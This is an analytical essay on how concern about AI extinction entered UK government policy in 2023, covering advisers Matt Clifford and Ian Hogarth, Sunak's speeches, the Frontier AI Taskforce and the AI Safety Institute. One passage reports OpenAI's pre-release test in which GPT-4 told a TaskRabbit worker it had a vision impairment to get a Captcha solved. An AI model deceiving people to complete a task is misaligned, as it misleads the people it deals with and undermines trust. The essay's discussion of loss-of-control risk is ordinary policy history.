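# The advisers and taskforce leaders who brought AI extinction concern into the UK government in 2023

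## The people, their posts and how influence can be judged

In 2023 the British government, led by Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, assembled a research team to examine the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. It hosted the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November, and turned the team into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). People from outside government held posts at each stage. Matt Clifford, an investor, advised on the design of the team and later prepared the summit. Ian Hogarth, also an investor, chaired the team. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a policy institute, published a report in June 2023 that proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI.

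Prime Minister Sunak spoke of AI as an opportunity for growth, but within months he was hosting talks on catastrophe. In the UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April 2023, he said AI offered "enormous opportunities to grow our economy". The new taskforce was to spend its money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The headline already included the word "safe" because, as technology secretary Michelle Donelan explained, the public and business had to trust these systems before they would adopt them. Thirty days later, Sunak met the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with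 leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

The government kept talking about growth. Even at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, named the opportunities of AI before the need to keep people safe. We therefore need to explain why the government added a fear of very large harm, which was absent from the April announcement but had a summit and an institute devoted to it by November. Perhaps a few advisers who already held that fear brought it into No 10, the prime minister's office in Downing Street. But the company heads could also have done so, as could the scientists who were then warning in public, and Sunak may have had reasons of his own.

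### Clifford, Hogarth and TBI

Clifford founded Entrepreneur First with Alice Bentinck in 2011. The firm backs would-be founders, introduces them to investors and helps them build technology start-ups. By 2023 he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state agency that funds ambitious research. In April ministers named him to advise the prime minister and the technology secretary on developing the taskforce while they looked for someone to chair it. In August Sunak made him one of his two representatives for the summit, alongside Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser. In the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, ministers pointed out that few people from the private sector had ever held a diplomatic post of this kind. The post was separate from Clifford's role as chair of ARIA.

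He left the summit post in November 2023 but returned to government under Labour, leading a review of AI opportunities from July 2024 and advising Keir Starmer on AI in the first half of 2025. His move to Anthropic was publicly announced on 2 September 2026. He resigned from ARIA four days later but is to stay as chair until 6 November, according to a letter from the science minister Chris McDonald (2026) to the Commons science committee. The Anthropic job came three years after he advised Sunak and is not evidence of what he advised.

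Hogarth studied engineering and machine learning at Cambridge and in 2007 co-founded Songkick, a service for finding concerts. In 2021 he co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm, and he has invested in more than 50 AI businesses. Since 2018 he has also written the State of AI report with Nathan Benaich. The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government’s AI taskforce* describes it as an annual review of the industry, safety research and the politics around them. He was appointed chair on 18 June 2023. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus of the coming months.

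The evidence for tracing influence differs between the two men. Hogarth had published his opinions on AI before he took office, so they are easy to date. Clifford's advice in the spring is much harder to recover, because the April press release describes his task but not what he told Sunak.

Tony Blair, Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) after he left office. It publishes policy proposals and advises governments. In 2023 it could try to persuade British ministers and officials, but it held no public office and had no role in running the taskforce.

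### Who takes the decisions

The power to act lay with Sunak, No 10 on his behalf, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which existed from February 2023 until July 2026. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its chain of command in its first progress report. The taskforce was functionally part of DSIT, and Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. DSIT's most senior civil servant, the Permanent Secretary, was the Accounting Officer, the official who answers for how public money is spent. DSIT ministers were accountable to Parliament for the taskforce, and the Treasury applied its usual spending controls.

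An outside appointee fits awkwardly into this chain. A minister takes decisions and defends them in Parliament. A civil servant is a politically neutral employee who stays on when ministers leave. Someone like Clifford comes in for a fixed purpose, may keep a business career alongside it, and has only the authority that ministers lend. This difference was clear when Clifford appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023 with Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT. In the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), the chair, Greg Clark, called Clifford's post "a limited tour of duty" and kept policy questions for Mian, "the permanent official". Clifford also deferred to Mian on the broader policy agenda. Hogarth's position was stronger because the government promised to delegate to him and the taskforce the power to make decisions quickly.

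Formal rank is a poor guide to influence when a department lacks people who know the subject. Hogarth wrote in the progress report that when he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom Donelan had recruited and who had paused his PhD to join in April. The department therefore had little expertise of its own with which to check outsiders' technical claims, which gave outsiders more room to influence policy. Yet Hogarth also credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" much of the British effort on frontier safety, so expert advice was already reaching ministers from inside the department before Hogarth started.

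The technology secretary also changed during the year. Donelan held the post in April, Chloe Smith in May and June, and Donelan again by August. Sunak was prime minister throughout, which is one reason to look at the information and advice he received to explain the government's shift towards concern about AI extinction.

### From March to November 2023

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security policy, and publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
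| 12 April | The *Financial Times* publishes an essay by Hogarth on the "race to God-like AI" |
| 24 April | Ministers give the Foundation Model Taskforce its first £100 million and name Clifford as adviser on its development |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety |
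| June | TBI publishes its report on AI |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce |
| 10 August | Clifford and Black become the prime minister's representatives for the summit |
| 7 September | The Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Clifford becomes vice-chair of its advisory board |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and AISI opens on the second day |
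| 10 November | Clifford's last day as summit representative |

The Taskforce has had several names. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that its developer has trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The first name therefore referred to a general technology with uses across the economy. In September 2023 the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said they had changed the name to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. The government formed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) from the Taskforce in November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

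### Extinction, catastrophe and the frontier

Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently removes human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is wider and includes very large-scale harm that need not threaten the whole species, such as an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack. Frontier AI was the British government's term in 2023 for general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. Clifford told the committee that what counted as frontier AI had been "a contentious issue" until 28 countries agreed on a shared account of it in the declaration they signed at Bletchley Park.

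People in government did not always distinguish extinction from catastrophe. In the same hearing, Clifford spoke of "more catastrophic risks" that arise as societies put more of their economic and social processes under the control of AI systems. A few minutes later he gave a terrorist's use of AI to build a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic risk. Handing over control is much closer to what writers on extinction have in mind than a bioweapon attack, which is a case of misuse by people. A minister who orders tests of whether AI can help people build bioweapons may be worried about human extinction or only about terrorism, and the order alone doesn't show which.

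The best-known expression of the extinction worry appeared on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) first lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The list with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The signatories therefore included the chief executives of all three companies that Sunak had met six days earlier.

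The one-sentence statement gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen and recommends no policy. Its publishers wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. That could well help explain why a prime minister felt able to raise the subject in public, but not why Britain responded with a taskforce or a summit. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* connected the statement to the taskforce by quoting it in a report on Hogarth's appointment. The government's own announcement refers to risks and safety throughout but never mentions extinction.

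### Four tests of influence

An adviser who agrees with a policy has not necessarily caused it. A claim that he did has to pass four tests.

- **Timing:** did the advice come before the decision?
- **Access:** did it reach the person who decided?
- **Match:** does the decision resemble the advice in some unusual detail?
- **Rival causes:** would something else explain the decision equally well?

Timing and access can rule out a claim that an adviser influenced a decision, but they do little to establish one, since a prime minister hears from many people before he acts. A match between the advice and the decision is better evidence, and it is stronger the less likely the matching detail would have been without the advice. Many people in 2023 wanted more research on AI safety, so a decision to fund some is weak evidence that any one of them influenced it. An unusual institutional design that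 only one adviser had proposed would be far stronger evidence. Even then, the adviser and the government may have taken the idea from a common source, so rival causes must be tested separately.

TBI's report came out in June, after the government had announced the Taskforce in March and funded it in April, so its publication cannot have led to the Taskforce's creation, however closely its advice matches the decision. The people who wrote it may have given ministers or officials the same advice in private during the winter, as people who write such reports often do, but showing this would require evidence such as the record of a meeting or the account of someone who was present. The report could still have contributed to later government decisions, including the Taskforce's new name in September and the founding of AISI.

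Influence on the summit is harder to judge. Sunak announced it on 7 June, so neither Hogarth's appointment on 18 June nor Clifford's as representative in August can have prompted it. However, Hogarth's essay had been in print since April, and Clifford had been advising Sunak on the Taskforce for six weeks. The timing means that both men could have influenced the decision, and Clifford also had access to Sunak. The announcements of Clifford's posts do not record what, if anything, he advised about a summit, and in his evidence to MPs he attributed the decision to the prime minister. Sunak's meeting with the three company heads and the publication of the extinction statement are strong rival explanations, since both came in the fortnight before the announcement.

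## How the government's own words changed between March and November 2023

Ministers mentioned existential risk from AI in a white paper, a formal statement of policy plans, which Michelle Donelan presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The mention took up half a sentence, and it came before Clifford became an adviser on the Taskforce and before Hogarth published his essay. Seven months later Sunak raised the subject himself in a televised speech. The official texts in between make it possible to date the change fairly closely.

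### March and April: safety as a condition of growth

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) mentions existential risk once, in a box about how the government would assess risk. Ministers wanted a central team to watch for dangers that no single regulator covered, including some of "high impact but low probability". They gave as examples the use of AI in ways that threaten biosecurity and "existential risks" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In the next paragraph, they wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk rather than intervening in all cases". They expected to publish a draft register of AI risks a year or more later.

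Growth was much more prominent. Of the framework's three aims, ministers put "drive growth and prosperity" ahead of public trust and British leadership in AI. Trust was also partly an economic aim, because people who distrusted AI would be reluctant to use it, which would reduce demand for AI products.

Ministers illustrated the dangers with six invented cases. In one, somebody uses AI to make a pornographic fake of a real person. In another, a lender's AI tool, trained on biased data, leads the company to offer people different terms because of their race or gender. The other cases are a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, household devices that record private conversations, AI-generated disinformation, and hackers with little skill who use a language model for phishing. None of the cases involves people losing control of an AI system. Ministers did discuss systems that make decisions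 without the "ongoing control of a human", but they treated this as a problem of legal responsibility, since it may be hard to say who should answer for any harm such a system does.

"Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation," Donelan wrote in the foreword. Existing regulators would apply five principles, among them safety, fairness and transparency, each in its own field. If the voluntary system proved too weak, ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to take account of the principles. They thought it "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

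Two passages are closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Ministers described alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, as "an important area of research", and their footnotes cite the AI companies Anthropic and Conjecture. They also suggested that the government could monitor language models by the amount of computing power developers use to train them, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. The footnote to this passage cites a 2022 submission by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. So whoever drafted the white paper had read some of this literature by March. The half-sentence on existential risk has no footnote, so its source is unknown.

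The announcement of the Taskforce's first £100 million, on 24 April, focused more narrowly on growth than the white paper had. The UK government wanted "sovereign" capability, meaning enough British capacity in foundation models for public services to benefit from them, and it wanted businesses to adopt the technology widely. It modelled the Taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. It cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth, and a prediction that AI would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade.

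Safety was already prominent in April. Donelan called the safety and reliability of AI systems "the greatest capability we can develop" and promised that the Taskforce would prioritise them. But she valued safety and reliability as a way to win trust and so speed up adoption, and the press release does not mention extinction, loss of control or catastrophe. Pieters (2023) shared the release on a discussion forum the day after it came out, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, and concluded that the main motive appeared to be faster economic growth, which is a fair reading of the release's wording.

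### May and June: "existential threats" and a new account of the £100 million

The word "existential" returned on 24 May, eight weeks after the white paper, in the joint statement from Sunak and the three company heads. The UK government statement said "the PM and CEOs" discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". People have often credited the phrase to Sunak, but the statement attributes other points to him alone. He "made clear" that AI was the defining technology of the time, said that regulation would need to keep pace with it, and spoke about better public services.

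The statement is good evidence that the subject came up and that No 10 was willing to say so in public, but it doesn't show who raised it or whether Sunak thought the threats were real. LBC's headline, *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023), attributes the discussion to both Sunak and the AI leaders. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors already worried about AI extinction, someone posted the statement under the title *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, which presents the shared discussion as a remark by Sunak.

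Little else in the statement differs from the March policy. Sunak and the company heads endorsed the white paper's "agile" approach, and the companies agreed to work with the Taskforce on improving public services. They also said the Taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety", which would inform international approaches. This gave the Taskforce a role in safety beyond winning the trust of British customers.

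Two weeks later, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* said the summit was meant to agree measures to "evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". The release's opening points don't specify these risks, but they do mention that global companies were expanding their AI work in Britain and that Sunak was confirming new university scholarships. Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) carried text in which officials cited a warning given by "dozens of leading experts" the week before, which must be the 30 May statement on extinction. Sunak was more hopeful in remarks quoted by DIGIT, a technology news site, recalling that people had invented "paradigm-shifting new technologies" many times and had "harnessed them for the good of humanity".

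The announcement also applied the word "frontier" more widely. In the white paper, ministers had used it for the "frontier researchers" they wanted to consult. Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported that the summit would consider the risks of AI "including frontier systems". The most advanced models were now a subject for policy themselves, whereas in March ministers had insisted on regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology.

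On 12 June Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, began with the economy. He told an audience of technology entrepreneurs that growth was one of his five priorities and that he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world in which to start a technology business. He turned to danger only after listing the country's strengths and the medical promise of AI. He said the "very pioneers of AI" were warning about threats ranging from damage to "our values and freedoms" to "the most extreme risks of all", but he did not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The advance extracts in the UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* follow the same order, with medical breakthroughs first and the promise to proceed safely after them.

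The more telling change in this speech was in how Sunak described the £100 million. In April the money was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services. Seven weeks later, in June, he announced no extra funds for the Taskforce but cited the same £100 million as proof that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He also put "cutting edge safety research" first in his plans for AI and announced that the three companies would give early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes, a commitment absent from the May statement.

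*UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), a commentary published eight days later by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, described the speech as part of a move away from an "innovation-first approach, in favour of greater regulation". The speech gives this some support, since Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The firm was right that concern with safety was growing, but its claim about regulation was premature, because Sunak proposed no new rule or power for British regulators and his own strategy consisted of research, a summit and better public services.

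Over the summer the government kept both themes. When Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce on 18 June, Sunak said in the UK government announcement that progress in AI meant greater opportunities "to grow our economy", and that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to see that it develops safely. Even after renaming the Taskforce, ministers repeated its April purpose in a statement of 19 September, published by UK Parliament, telling MPs they had set it up to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

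### The speech of 26 October

Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger six days before the summit, at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said it would have been easier to talk about AI's opportunities, but he had to be honest about the risks. The government published its own analysis of those risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

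He then went further than in June, saying that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" there was "even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely". He gave that warning in his own words, but for extinction he read out the statement that hundreds of experts had made in May.

He immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still thought the government should act, because the consequences would be so serious and because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks".

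Some press coverage lost these distinctions. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented the warning as Sunak's, although the article made clear that he was quoting experts. The headline also changed the experts' claim, which was that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not that the dangers are equally large.

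On legislation, Sunak was as cautious as Donelan had been in March. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, calling this a point of principle. He argued that Britain should encourage innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*, published the same day, reports that he repeated both reasons when journalists pressed him afterwards, and added that Britain's approach had historically been the right one. Ministers had already made both arguments in the white paper, where they warned against burdening business and wanted stronger evidence before deciding on new law.

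He proposed instead that the state test AI. Only the companies that developed AI were testing its safety, he said, and the government should not rely on them "marking their own homework". A new AI Safety Institute would examine new types of AI for every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The long-term aim was an international effort to ensure that systems were safe before their release. In March ministers had planned to monitor existential risk from a central team alongside the regulators, but by October they were building a body that could examine the models themselves.

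The Confederation of British Industry (CBI, 2023), the employers' lobby, mostly supported the speech. It welcomed the promise not to rush regulation, but asked the government to put equal effort into helping firms adopt AI now, which it estimated could add £38 billion to the British economy by 2030. It evidently feared that "frontier" questions were taking up too much of the government's attention.

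### Replacement or addition?

| Text, 2023 | Growth | Present harms | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, white paper, 29 March | "Drive growth and prosperity" | Six invented cases, including deepfakes, biased lending and phishing | "existential risks", as an example of "low probability" |
| UK government, Taskforce funding, 24 April | "enormous opportunities to grow our economy" | No specific harm | No mention |
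| UK government, joint statement with company heads, 24 May | "transforming industries" | "disinformation and national security" | "existential threats", discussed by "The PM and CEOs" |
| UK government, summit announcement, 7 June (opening points) | Companies "expanding their AI work in the UK" | No specific harm | "the most significant risks from AI" |
| Sunak, London Tech Week, 12 June | "the more we innovate, the more we grow" | Threats to "our values and freedoms" | "the most extreme risks of all" |
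| Sunak, Royal Society, 26 October | "new opportunities for economic growth" | "cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud" | "humanity could lose control of AI completely" |

The growth column has an entry in every row, so the common description of 2023 as a turn from growth to risk is misleading. Spending commitments continued too. In the white paper, Donelan listed £900 million for a supercomputer and an AI research facility. The government cited roughly the same sum in April, and Sunak cited it again in June. In October he spoke of "almost a billion pounds" for a supercomputer, which is probably the same commitment. On the day he announced the safety institute, he promised a further £100 million for AI research into treatments for previously incurable diseases, as much as the Taskforce had received in April.

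Ministers continued to justify safety policy on economic grounds. Sunak argued in October that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, much as Donelan had argued in April that safe systems would win customers. The government also kept its light approach to regulation after the summit. When ministers eventually responded to the white paper consultation, they kept the original title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and praised the AI Safety Institute in the foreword.

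Across AI policy as a whole, the government kept its growth programme and added a concern with extreme risk. The Taskforce was the exception, at least in the prime minister's own descriptions, where safety largely displaced its earlier purpose. In April the government had justified the Taskforce's £100 million by citing infrastructure and procurement, but in June and October Sunak presented the money as safety funding and mentioned neither.

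The government's stated view of the odds barely moved. It called existential risk "low probability" in March and placed loss of control among the "most unlikely" cases in October. But ministers came to think an unlikely disaster required more of them. In March they proposed to monitor the risk and defended the need to tolerate some risk. In October Sunak said of the risks that leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". To persuade him of this, someone would only have had to convince him that a small chance of extinction was worth a prime minister's time and £100 million, not that extinction was likely.

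Different occasions explain some of the contrast. A white paper on regulation has to cover lending and medical devices, while a speech given days before a safety summit naturally focuses on danger. Sunak may have worried about extreme risks in April and seen no reason to mention them in a press release about funding. His new description of the Taskforce's money is harder to explain this way, because he gave it to entrepreneurs, who would have been glad to hear about investment in infrastructure.

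The main change in the texts therefore came between 24 April and 12 June. Clifford was advising on the Taskforce throughout that period, while Hogarth had published his essay but was not yet chair. Either man may have influenced the change, but the texts do not record who drafted each sentence or whose advice lay behind it.

To support his concern, Sunak cited the "pioneers of AI" in his June speech, and the biggest developers and the experts behind the extinction statement in his October speech. He mentioned neither Clifford nor Hogarth in either speech. This is weak evidence that his concern came from the scientists and company heads, since a prime minister who wants to persuade the public will cite famous scientists even if an adviser first showed him their warning.

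## What Hogarth and Clifford said about extinction

Hogarth and Clifford had both talked publicly about AI destroying humanity before Sunak mentioned "the most extreme risks of all" on 12 June 2023. Hogarth wrote about it in April, in a long essay for the *Financial Times*, when he was an investor with no government post. Clifford discussed it on television on 5 June, after six weeks advising on the Taskforce. Hogarth was far more alarmed and wanted governments to take much stronger measures than Britain took that year. Clifford worried most about weapons and was so guarded about extinction that journalists disagreed over whether he thought it possible.

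### Hogarth's "deep fear"

At a dinner in London in February 2023, Hogarth asked an AI researcher how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. By AGI he meant a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task a human can. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher said. Hogarth (2023) acknowledged in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. But he went home thinking about his four-year-old son, and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth "without democratic oversight".

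Hogarth found the abbreviation AGI too weak and wrote "God-like AI" instead. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. This goes further than his definition of AGI, since a machine could match people at every task and still be unable to transform the world. Later in the essay he noted that much of the debate depends on whether AGI would be God-like or "merely 'human level'", but in his own warning he assumed it would be God-like. The researcher at the dinner had been talking about AGI, so his answer does not show when God-like AI might arrive. Hogarth thought that was "exceptionally difficult to predict".

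Hogarth warned that God-like AI "could usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", but did not say how likely this was. He relied partly on statements by AI developers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

To explain how AI could cause extinction, Hogarth borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, and insists that the by-products be non-toxic and not harm fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly dies. Nobody intends any harm, but the instructions don't mention protecting the oxygen,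 and the system can carry them out on a planetary scale. This is a thought experiment, so it offers little evidence of how likely extinction is.

Hogarth's evidence from existing systems was weaker. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether the model could get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Hogarth presented this as a sign that models were starting to find ways to deceive people. But the testers had given GPT-4 the task and asked it what to do next, so the test showed that it could lie to finish an assigned task, not that it was pursuing aims of its own.

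Much of Hogarth's essay is about competition between AI companies. From his conversations with their leaders, he concluded that they sincerely expected AGI to do enormous good, that each thought the world would be better off if his own organisation controlled it, and that they wanted a place in history. The belief that it matters who builds AGI first gives every company a reason to hurry, even if all of them would rather go slower. Many of the leaders admitted to him in private that they had no way yet to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome governments stepping in. Growing investment added to the pressure, from the $23 million DeepMind had raised in 2012 to the $20 billion that at least eight organisations had raised in total by 2023.

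Very little of this money went to making AI safe, as Hogarth had pointed out before. For the 2021 State of AI report, he and Benaich found that the main AGI companies employed fewer than 100 researchers on alignment. DeepMind had 2 per cent of its staff on it and OpenAI about 7 per cent. This was a much milder warning than one about the end of humanity. Hogarth wrote that the concerns his work had raised over several years "solidified" into "deep fear" at the February dinner, about four months before Sunak made him chair of the Taskforce.

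Hogarth thought present harms mattered as well as the danger of extinction, and he wanted governments to deal with present and future harms at the same time. He mentioned a Belgian man who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. He also reported opposing views. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called people with concerns like his "doomers". The research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a critic of the AI industry, described talk of dangerous God-like AI as "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital.

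### What Hogarth wanted governments to do

Hogarth blamed himself as well as the companies. He had been backing AI start-ups since 2014 and was a small shareholder in Anthropic. He praised Anthropic for having 42 per cent of its team on alignment in 2021, but thought it was "locked in the same race" as its rivals. He promised to make no new investments in companies that contributed to the race, though he would still back start-ups working on safety or on narrow uses of AI.

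His main idea was to regulate AI according to its danger. Governments could treat narrow AI like a new medicine, which a regulator approves after trials. They could treat attempts to build God-like AI like "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities. Governments control that research strictly and have sometimes halted it.

Hogarth described an extreme version of the stricter regime in a thought experiment he called "The Island". Experts would try to build God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Any attempt to build it elsewhere would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until the system was "provably safe". He cited Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory, as a precedent, because scientists there do potentially dangerous research without a profit motive. The Island was hypothetical, but he ended by supporting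 "a practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation". His support is good evidence that he meant what he said, since the plan would presumably have reduced the value of his Anthropic shares.

He also supported short-term measures, and had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought governments had until the end of 2023 to control access to the most advanced chips, because companies would then start training models with up to 100 times as much computing power. He wanted legislators to question company heads under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) summarised him as asking companies to be "open to some kind of governmental oversight", which greatly understates his proposal to outlaw their central project.

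Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* was apparently the most read story on the newspaper's website, according to the person who reposted it on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about extinction from AI. It is quite possible that people in No 10 saw it. But Britain imposed no pause in 2023 and left the building of advanced AI to companies, so Hogarth's most distinctive proposals do not match what the government did.

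Hogarth complained that only the AI companies could examine models as they were before safety training. Two months later, Sunak announced that three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models. This is weak evidence of Hogarth's influence, because anyone who wanted the state to study AI would have asked for access.

On 6 June, The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported that Sunak would propose to President Biden an international AI research body similar to Cern. Hogarth had also used Cern as a model eight weeks earlier, but he wanted the new organisation to replace the race between private companies. Nothing in the article suggests that Sunak would ask companies to give up their work. TBI also proposed a public laboratory, Sentinel, in June, so Hogarth was not the only possible source of such ideas.

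### Clifford's interview on TalkTV

Clifford appeared on *First Edition*, a TalkTV programme, six days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The Press Association (PA), a British news agency, wrote a detailed account of the interview. The Irish Times and LBC (2023) both carried it under the headline *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two years*.

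Clifford said the near-term risks of AI were "actually pretty scary", because people could already use it to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyber attacks. He said existential risk would arise if people in effect created "a new species" more intelligent than themselves. He was explaining to viewers what he thought "the letter writers were talking about" in the extinction statement, and he didn't predict that such a species would appear or kill anyone.

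Clifford accepted part of the reasoning behind the concern about extinction. Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor* quotes him as saying that if people built an AI more intelligent than themselves and did not know how to control it, this would create "a potential for all sorts of risks". Asked what kept him awake at night, he said that the developers of the leading systems "freely admit" they cannot fully explain why those systems behave as they do. Hogarth had made the same point in April, writing that developers don't really program large AI systems but "grow them".

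The interview contains two claims about the next two years, which reporters mixed up. The first was that computers might surpass human intelligence within that time. Clifford put this at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning it was among the fastest forecasts. The second was that models expected in two years could make biological or cyber attacks dangerous enough to "kill many humans – not all humans". Mugglehead's headline presented the first claim as Clifford's own prediction. The business and technology news site Verdict wrote that society might have just two years to save the world, although none of the remarks it quoted contains a deadline.

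Reports also differ on what Clifford said about the chance of extinction. According to Verdict, he believed there was a "zero" percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In PA's account, which The Irish Times and LBC both published, he replied to the same question, "I think it is not zero." The Independent also has "not zero". PA's version is almost certainly right, because it gives the whole sentence, while Verdict quotes a single word and probably dropped the "not". Clifford's next remark, that attacks could kill many people but not all, may have made the mistake harder to notice.

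"Not zero" is still a very weak claim, since it covers a chance of one in a million as well as one in three. The interviewer had asked for a percentage, so Clifford could have said that extinction was likely, but he didn't. He said the focus now should be on learning how to control these models, "because right now we don't". He also told viewers that AI could cure diseases and make the economy more productive.

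Clifford later said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. In a Twitter post quoted by Verdict, he wrote that the short- and long-term risks were real and that it was right to think "hard and urgently" about them, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". He does not take back anything he had said on air in either report. He seems to have thought the headlines made a warning about weapons sound like a forecast of mass death.

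The day after the interview, Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, told an industry conference that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing, The Independent reported. Scully thought AI might lead to either a dystopia or a utopia, so he wasn't dismissing the danger, but he clearly didn't want it to dominate the discussion. Sunak announced the safety summit the day after Scully spoke.

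### How far the two men agreed

| | Hogarth, April 2023 | Clifford, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of extinction | No figure, but God-like AI "could" destroy humanity | "not zero" |
| Timescale | Very hard to predict, but governments must act during 2023 | Attacks that kill many people possible with the models of two years' time |
| Mechanism | A superintelligent system that its makers cannot control | Weapons first, and later an uncontrolled intelligence greater than humans |
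| Remedy | A pause, limits on access to chips and a Cern-like organisation | Research on control, and regulation on a global scale |

Hogarth proposed stronger measures against extinction than Clifford did. He would have made it a crime for a private company to build the most advanced AI, which is an extreme thing to ask for unless the danger is substantial. Clifford wanted international rules, but he didn't call for anyone to stop building AI. Neither man gave a probability, so we can't tell from their statements which of them thought extinction more likely.

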